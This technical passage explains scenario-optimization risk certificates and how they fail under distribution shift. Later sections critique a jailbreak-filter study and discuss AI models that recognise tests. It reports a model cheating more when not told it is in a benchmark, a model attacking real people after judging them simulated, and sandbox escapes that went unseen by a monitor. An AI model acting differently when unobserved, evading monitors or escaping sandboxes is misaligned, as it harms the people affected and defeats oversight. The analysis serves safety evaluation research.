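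To certify a schedule, the user counts the different days on which these peaks occurred. The certificate holds for any schedule that covers the sampled demand, even one from a heuristic that stopped early. In twelve tests with data from different parts of the year, computing the certificate took 0.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 4 hours and 33 minutes for pruning. Pruning sometimes found slightly fewer days, so its certificates were at most a little tighter.

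Since the count cannot exceed 24, the user can also choose the sample size in advance. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10^−6, 533 days are enough. Gallo and colleagues also describe a procedure that collects data in stages and stops earlier if few days set the peaks. In 100 runs, it never needed more than 376 days.

The argument carries over to discarded days. If a schedule fails on a discarded day, demand in some hour of that day exceeds the remaining days' peak for that hour. The hourly peaks therefore violate every discarded scenario that the schedule violates, and the discarding theorem applies to the peaks with d = 24. With 1,000 sampled days and β = 10^−6, the certified risk is 5.4% if the schedule covers every day and 9.6% if the operator drops the ten that are hardest to cover.

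### What a low complexity proves

β is the share of false certificates among all samples, whatever their complexity, so the theorem does not establish how reliable certificates are when the complexity is, say, 3. If an observation has probability q, the share of false certificates among samples with that observation could be as high as β/q.

In repeated runs of the control example with 1,000 scenarios, the complexity was 3 about 5% of the time. With β = 10^−6, at most about one in 50,000 of the certificates issued at that complexity is false. This bound is β/q, where q is the probability that the complexity is 3, and someone with a single sample does not know q. If q were one in a million, the bound would be one, and every certificate issued at that complexity could be false.

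Garatti and Campi, in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* (2023), prove that the data alone cannot support a claim of this kind. They also show that a fairly weak assumption about how the complexity is distributed allows strong conclusions.

This matters most when results are selected by complexity. If a team repeats a design on 100 fresh samples and publishes the result with the lowest complexity, it may be selecting a sample for which the low value is misleading. The union bound still applies, so the probability that any of the 100 guarantees fails is at most 100β.

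### Neural networks

In principle, the 2018 bound covers a neural network, because training turns a sample into a decision. The random seed and all other settings have to stay the same when the user trains on the support list alone. But ordinary training adjusts the weights in response to every example, so removing any one example changes the network slightly. The support list is therefore the whole sample, and the certified risk is 100%.

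A different training procedure avoids this. It starts with an empty list and an initial network, adds the scenario that the network violates most, retrains on the list, and repeats until the network satisfies every sampled scenario. Running the procedure on the final list alone adds the same scenarios and produces the same network. If it stops after adding 20 of 1,000 scenarios, the certified risk is again 11.2% at β = 10^−6, regardless of how many weights the network has. If the network can only memorize, the procedure keeps adding scenarios until the certified risk is too high to be useful.

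Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, takes another route that needs no support list. It measures how comfortably the decision satisfies each scenario. Suppose scenario θ requires f(x, θ) ≤ 0. The decision gets a penalty of zero if f is at most −γ, a penalty of one if f is zero or more, and something in between otherwise. With probability at least 1 − β, every possible decision satisfies

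V(x) ≤ average penalty on the sample + (2/γ)·R + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

where R (the Rademacher complexity) measures how well the available constraint functions could match random noise. The number of variables does not appear directly. Since the bound holds for all decisions at once, the user may discard scenarios by any rule and stop training at any point, and violated scenarios simply raise the average penalty. The last term alone is 8.3% for N = 1,000 and β = 10^−6, however, so this bound cannot certify a low risk without much more data.

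For learned safety certificates, the count that applies depends on the choice of function. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, fit a barrier function, which shows that a system in a safe state will stay safe in the next step. If the function is a polynomial with m unknown coefficients, the fitting problem is convex and the count is d = m. They use a bound from learning theory for functions that are not convex in their unknowns, which typically needs more samples. They also question earlier guarantees for such systems, some of which reuse the full β at each stage of the analysis or apply a bound for a fixed function to one chosen from the data.

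### Reachable sets

Dietrich and colleagues compare three ways to certify an estimated reachable set of an oscillator. They first fit an ellipse to 1,500 sampled end states, then keep its shape and adjust only its size. The second step optimizes a single number, so d = 1 is correct as long as the size is set on fresh samples. An optimizer that refits all five parameters of the ellipse while discarding scenarios would need d = 5. For 1,047 samples, six discards and β = 10^−9, the discarding theorem bounds the violation probability at 3.4% with d = 1 and 4.7% with d = 5.

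Dietrich and colleagues discard six of the 1,047 samples for a risk limit of 5%. They take this number from the explicit formula; the theorem's original condition allows 15. Conformal prediction with the same nominal error rate leaves out 51 samples and shrinks the set by 3.2 units of area, compared with 0.2 for the scenario method. But it limits the risk to 5% only on average, so with 1,047 samples the actual risk exceeds 5% about 46% of the time. Dietrich and colleagues need 72,347 samples to bring the two methods close together, and the scenario method then discards 3,231 of them.

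They also correct an error in Lin and Bansal's 2024 verification of neural reachable tubes, which counted the test samples that fell outside the learned set and then used this count to choose the error rate for conformal prediction. The error rate must be fixed before anyone sees the violations. A union bound over all possible counts repairs the guarantee and gives an average certified risk of 2.8% for 1,500 test samples. Testing the finished set on the same number of fresh samples gives 2.3%, because that method allows for a random number of violations from the start.

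### A learned drone-racing policy

In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) verify a neural policy that has to overtake another drone and fly through a gate. For their global certificate, they sample 158 pairs of nearby starting states and apply the same controls to both members of each pair. At every time step, they record the largest distance between the two paths in any pair. These distances determine how much safety margin the policy needs. The network's weights do not count as variables, because the policy was already trained and only the distances depend on the sample.

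The sample size of 158 comes from the explicit formula with d = 1, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001. This is the right count for the distance at one time step, but for the certificate, the limits at all of the roughly 30 steps must hold simultaneously. With d = 30, the 158 pairs certify a risk of at most about 29%, and certifying 10% would take about 490 pairs.

Solving first and then counting the pairs that set the limits might recover the original figure. The pair that drifts apart the most at one step will often do so at the next, so a few pairs may set all the limits. If no more than three do, the later bound gives 9.9%. The user would only have to record which pair sets the limit at each step.

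The method also tries to extend the certified region while the drone is flying. It draws 158 starting states from a ball around a point on the region's edge and simulates the policy from each. If the policy fails from any of them, the method shrinks the ball to exclude the failure and draws a new batch. Smith and colleagues treat the last batch as the verification and leave a guarantee for the whole process to future work. The rule for repeated tests already provides one, because the method fixes each ball before drawing the batch that tests it. If the policy fails more than 10% of the time in a ball, the probability that a batch contains no failures is below 6 × 10^−8. Over a thousand batches, the probability of accepting any such ball is below 6 × 10^−5, far less than the permitted 0.001.

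## When the decision meets a different distribution from the one sampled

The drone policy's certificates are based on simulated flights. A real race may include gusts and sensor delays that the simulator leaves out, and no choice of N or β makes the certificates apply there. All the bounds have this limit because they apply to a fresh scenario from the sampled distribution P. A user who knows how far the new distribution is from P can correct for the difference, but a strongly optimized decision tends to need the full correction.

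### The basic correction

Let Q be the distribution that the decision meets in use, and let V_P(x) and V_Q(x) be the violation probabilities of x under the two distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P,Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

The scenarios that x violates form one such event, and hence

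V_Q(x) ≤ V_P(x) + TV(P,Q).

If V_P(x) ≤ ε holds with probability at least 1 − β, then V_Q(x) ≤ ε + TV(P,Q) also holds with probability at least 1 − β. This follows because V_Q(x) ≤ V_P(x) + TV(P,Q) for every decision x, regardless of how the optimizer chose x or which scenarios it dropped.

The violation probability can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the sampled distribution and the new one. When demand in the running example shifts from [0,1] to [0,2], the violation probability of a stock of 1 rises from 0 to 0.5, and the total variation distance is also 0.5.

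Even a small distance between the two distributions means a much wider strip for a user who wants to keep the original risk limit. With 90 discards, the strip around 2,000 points has a certified risk of about 9.8%. If the user allows for a distance of 0.05 and still wants a total of 9.8%, only 4.8% remains for the sampled distribution. Among the rows Campi and Garatti tabulated, the user must then drop from 90 discards to 20, which widens the strip from 2.06 to 3.90. If the distance is 0.1, no sample is large enough to meet the 9.8% limit.

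A multiplicative correction is sometimes better. If no situation is more than c times as likely under Q as under P, then V_Q(x) ≤ c·V_P(x), so a certified risk of 0.1% becomes at most 0.3% for c = 3. But no finite c exists if Q includes situations that never occur under P.

The total variation distance can also be large when the change is harmless. If future demands are the old ones rounded up to the next hundredth, a stock of 0.80 still fails 20% of the time, but the distance is 1, its maximum, because the original continuous distribution gives the rounded values probability zero. In scenarios with many components, small changes to each can add up to a large distance. Shifting the mean of a normally distributed quantity by a tenth of its standard deviation gives a distance of 0.04, but doing the same to 100 independent quantities gives 0.38.

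The user can avoid these estimates by testing the finished decision on scenarios from Q, because the test only has to count that decision's failures. If the decision does not fail in any of 300 real cases, the test certifies a risk of at most 4.5% at β = 10^−6, however poor the original sample was.

### Why optimization finds the simulator's errors

A simulator is an attractive source for the sample because it can easily produce millions of scenarios. Its errors matter more for an optimized decision than for one chosen by habit.

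Suppose the firm with five warehouses uses simulated orders, and the programmer forgot the remote warehouse, which receives 4% of real orders. The total variation distance is 0.04. If the firm had always kept 100 units everywhere, the omission would do no harm. In the optimization problem, though, remote stock costs money and prevents no simulated failure, so the cheapest solution has none. Every remote order then fails, and

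V_Q(x) = 0.96·V_P(x) + 0.04,

which is nearly the most that the correction allows.

Simulating more orders lowers the certified risk, but the real failure rate never falls below 4%. With no discards and β = 10^−10, the certified risk is 1.7% for 2,000 orders, 0.17% for 20,000 and 0.017% for 200,000.

A simulator may also include every situation but model a design's performance inaccurately. Suppose every available design fails in 10% of cases, while the simulated failure rates are independent and normally distributed around 10%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The firm accepts any design with a simulated rate of at most 5%, so any design it accepts has twice the permitted risk. A single design has a 0.6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 46% among 100 designs and 99.8% among 1,000.

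When the scenarios are simulated, a wider search is more likely to find a design whose failure rate the simulator gets badly wrong, and simulating more scenarios only measures that wrong rate more precisely. A better search over discards does not threaten the certificate in this way, because it takes place within a sample from the right distribution. The total variation correction remains valid with a simulator, because if the simulated failure rate is off by five percentage points for even one design, the simulator's distribution is at least 0.05 away from the real one. But the firm would need to know that distance to apply the correction, and it cannot learn it from the simulator.

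Real tests can expose the error, as long as their results do not guide so many redesigns that the test cases become design data.

### World models as a source of scenarios

Some proposals for AI safety would base a formal guarantee on a simulator of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety once it exceeds certain levels of risk or capability. The proposed framework has a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification under the world model. Where a complete proof is out of reach, the verifier could use a scenario bound, with scenarios drawn from the world model.

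Since simulated scenarios are easy to generate in large numbers, ε and β could both be tiny, and nearly all the remaining doubt would be about the model. Even a proof that the system never fails in the world model would leave that doubt, because it gives V_P = 0 and the correction then gives only V_Q ≤ TV(P,Q). A planner that searches the model for good plans is also an optimizer, and some plans will look good only because the model is wrong about them.

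One partial remedy is to certify the decision under several world models. If the real distribution is a mixture of them, its violation probability is a weighted average of theirs:

V_Q(x) = w₁V₁(x) + … + w_J V_J(x).

If the violation probability is at most 1% under each of three models, it is also at most 1% under every mixture of them, and the probability that this guarantee fails is at most the sum of the three values of β. The developer therefore doesn't have to decide which model is right. But if all three models leave out the same 5% of real situations, the limit rises to about 6%, and adding a fourth model with the same omission would not lower it.

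### A margin against many small errors

The Wasserstein distance suits small measurement errors better than the total variation distance does. It is the smallest average distance that scenarios must move to turn P into Q. Rounding each demand up to the next hundredth moves it by at most 0.01, so the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.01, although the total variation distance is 1.

A safety margin turns this distance into a limit on risk. Let V_R(x) be the probability that x fails for a fresh scenario or for any other scenario within a distance R of it. If scenarios move by μ on average, Markov's inequality says that at most a share μ/R of them move further than R. The margin covers all the others, and therefore

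V_Q(x) ≤ V_R(x) + μ/R.

In the running example, suppose a stock of 0.80 has a risk of 20%. Raising the stock to 0.85 gives a margin of R = 0.05, and if demands then move by 0.001 on average, the risk is at most 22%.

*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a car park whose manager uses the batteries of parked electric cars to store energy for nearby households. The manager must schedule energy trades over twelve time steps without knowing when cars will leave or how much battery capacity will be available. The program adds six perturbed copies of each sampled scenario and penalizes violations, as in the relaxation method. The complexity s, which accounts for the perturbations, gives a certified risk ε(s), and the bound on the risk under any distribution within distance μ of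 the sampled one is ε(s) + μ/R.

A larger radius R adds less to the limit but usually brings more scenarios into the count, which raises ε(s). With the study's μ of 0.001, a radius of 0.01 adds ten percentage points and a radius of 0.04 adds 2.5. For the test under changed distributions, Pantazis and colleagues try 30 radii between 0.003 and 0.25, divide a total β of 10^−5 equally among them, and keep the radius with the lowest total limit.

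In a separate comparison with radii from 0 to 0.04, increasing the sample from 500 to 1,000 scenarios reduced violations considerably and raised the cost slightly. A further test covered schedules based on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 scenarios under 40 perturbed distributions, with 10,000 test scenarios for each. The robust schedule's average violation rate stayed below its certified limit at every sample size. An ordinary schedule, computed without perturbed copies, failed much more often, and with 2,000 scenarios its violation rate exceeded the limit certified for the robust schedule.

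These results support the method for mild disturbances of synthetic data. They do not test the worst case, because the perturbed distributions were not chosen to hurt a particular schedule, and an average over 40 of them can hide a bad result on one. The theorem covers the worst case, but only within the distance μ, which the manager has to choose. Pantazis and colleagues suggest calibrating μ from historical variability, but that would not reveal a forgotten warehouse. Moving 4% of scenarios by a distance of 1 gives μ = 0.04, forty times the value in the study.

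### When the decision changes the distribution

Sometimes the decision itself changes the distribution. A fuller shelf may attract more customers, and a new spam filter leads spammers to write different messages. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, write P_x for the distribution that results when decision x is in use. The user samples N scenarios while x is in use and computes a new decision y from them. The 2008 theorem then bounds the probability that y fails under P_x, but once y replaces x, the scenarios come from P_y.

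Zhu and Han assume that the reaction is limited. For any fixed decision, the violation probability changes by at most L·‖x − x′‖ when the decision in use changes from x to x′. Applied to y, this gives

violation probability of y under P_y ≤ ε + L·‖y − x‖,

with probability at least 1 − β. The correction is small if people react weakly or the new decision is close to the old one. A small change in the decision is easy to check, but L has to come from some knowledge of how people react.

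A shop provides an example. Demand is uniform between 0 and 0.6 + 0.5x, where x is the stock, and the shopkeeper accepts a shortage on 20% of days. The shop starts with empty shelves. In each round, the shopkeeper learns the current demand distribution exactly, then chooses the stock that would give a 20% risk if demand stayed the same:

| Round | New stock | Highest possible demand before the change | Highest possible demand after the change | Actual risk |
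|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 21% |

In the first round, L is about 0.83 and the stock changes by 0.48, so the correction allows a risk of up to 60%. Later changes are smaller, and the stock approaches 0.80. At that level, the demand created by the stock gives the intended risk.

The process settles because each change in stock is only 0.4 times as large as the one before. Zhu and Han prove that repeated updating converges whenever this factor, K, is below one. K is smaller when the distribution reacts weakly, the cost is strongly curved and the constraint leaves ample slack. If demand in the shop rose by 1.5 for every unit of stock, K would be 1.2. The stock would then grow until it ran out of room, and each new stock level would fail on more than a third of days.

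They extend the result to sampled scenarios, with a sample that grows logarithmically from round to round, by assuming that the scenario solution approaches the solution of the chance-constrained problem as the sample grows. This assumption generally fails when the scenario program enforces every sampled constraint. In the shop, the highest of many sampled demands approaches the highest possible demand, so repeated sampling would lead to a stock of 1.2 instead of 0.8. That stock is very safe but 50% larger than necessary. If the share of discarded scenarios approached 20%, the stock would approach 0.8 instead.

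Once y is in use, the user can also test it on new scenarios from P_y without needing L or K, but people bear the failures that occur while the user collects the data.

### The guardrail example

Zhu and Han illustrate their method with a filter that protects a language model from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's safety rules. The filter should let harmless prompts through and block malicious ones. It represents each prompt as a vector z and computes the inner product ⟨w,z⟩ with a weight vector w. Each prompt has a label b, which is +1 if the prompt is harmless and −1 if it is malicious. A prompt counts as correctly classified if its margin b⟨w,z⟩ is at least 1.

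After seeing the filter, attackers rewrite their prompts, and the defender fits a new filter to the rewritten ones. In the paper's equations, an attacker who starts from prompt z₀ chooses z to maximize

b⟨w,z⟩ − c(‖z − z₀‖),

where c is the cost of changing the prompt. But b⟨w,z⟩ is the defender's margin. For a malicious prompt, maximizing it makes the filter more certain to block the prompt. The resulting move is z = z₀ + bαw, where α > 0 determines its size, and the new margin is

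b⟨w,z₀⟩ + α‖w‖².

The attack thus always helps the defender. An attacker trying to get past the filter would move in the opposite direction, which changes the plus sign before α‖w‖² to a minus. If ‖w‖ = 1, α = 2 and a malicious prompt has a margin of 1.5, the printed equations raise the margin to 3.5, whereas real evasion would lower it to −0.5 and let the prompt through.

The sign also affects whether a suitable filter exists. Zhu and Han suggest α = 1/(λ + κ‖w‖), which equals 2 in the example if λ = κ = 0.25. Making w longer increases the original margin but also makes the attacker move the prompt further. With the corrected sign, no filter in the same direction can give this prompt a margin above 0.18, and the required margin is 1. The method assumes that some filter meets the risk limit, which may be impossible against a real adversary.

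In the simulation, the filter and the prompts settle after a few rounds. This supports the convergence claim, but if the simulation follows the printed equations, it does not show resistance to an adversary. Zhu and Han do not report the share of jailbreaks that still get through when attackers try to lower the margin, which would be needed to show that resistance.

### Systems that can tell a test from real use

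The reaction can also come from the system under test. Developers sample its behaviour in test situations, but it may behave differently in real ones if it can tell them apart.

The total variation distance (TV) between test situations and real ones limits how accurately any system can tell them apart. If the two are equally common in a mixed set, the best possible judge sorts them correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2. If a system sorts them with 90% accuracy, the distance is therefore at least 0.8, and the correction is nearly useless. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has begun to measure how well models make this distinction. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examine this ability in four models as part of tests for sabotage of safety research. In related work, AISI compared simulated coding sessions with its own staff's Claude Code sessions.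 It also ran summaries of real tasks through the simulation to separate clues in the task from clues in the test environment.

Recognition alone does not create a gap in risk, because a system may notice a test and behave as usual. In a simple model, the system fails with probability v₁ when it takes the situation for a test and v₀ when it doesn't. If it takes a share r of tests and a share f of real situations for tests, then

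risk in use − risk in tests = (r − f)·(v₀ − v₁).

A gap needs both factors, and more test scenarios change neither of them.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on tests of models before release. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the findings, reports that in one test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. This figure is not a value for r, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is. We also can't infer anything about f from the figure.

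Evidence on the second factor is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post that its author, peralice, calls tentative, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in 7% when the prompt described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same description lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 recognised every test and never mistook real use for one, a tester would measure 7% while users faced 34%.

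In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six other models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one had large, opposite effects on its success rate. So v₁ depends on what the model thinks the test is about, and comparing only "test" with "no test" can miss the effect.

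A model can also mistake real use for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A large f is dangerous here because the model behaves worse when it believes that nothing is real. That belief does not explain all of the attacks, however, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

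Counting failures in real use would avoid the gap between P and Q, but only if someone notices the failures. AISI also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

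At most 55% of those attempts raised an alarm. If the same held in real use, a certified limit of 1% on attempts that raise an alarm would allow a total rate of at least 1.8%. The detection rate also comes from a test, so applying it to real use assumes that the model behaves the same way in both.
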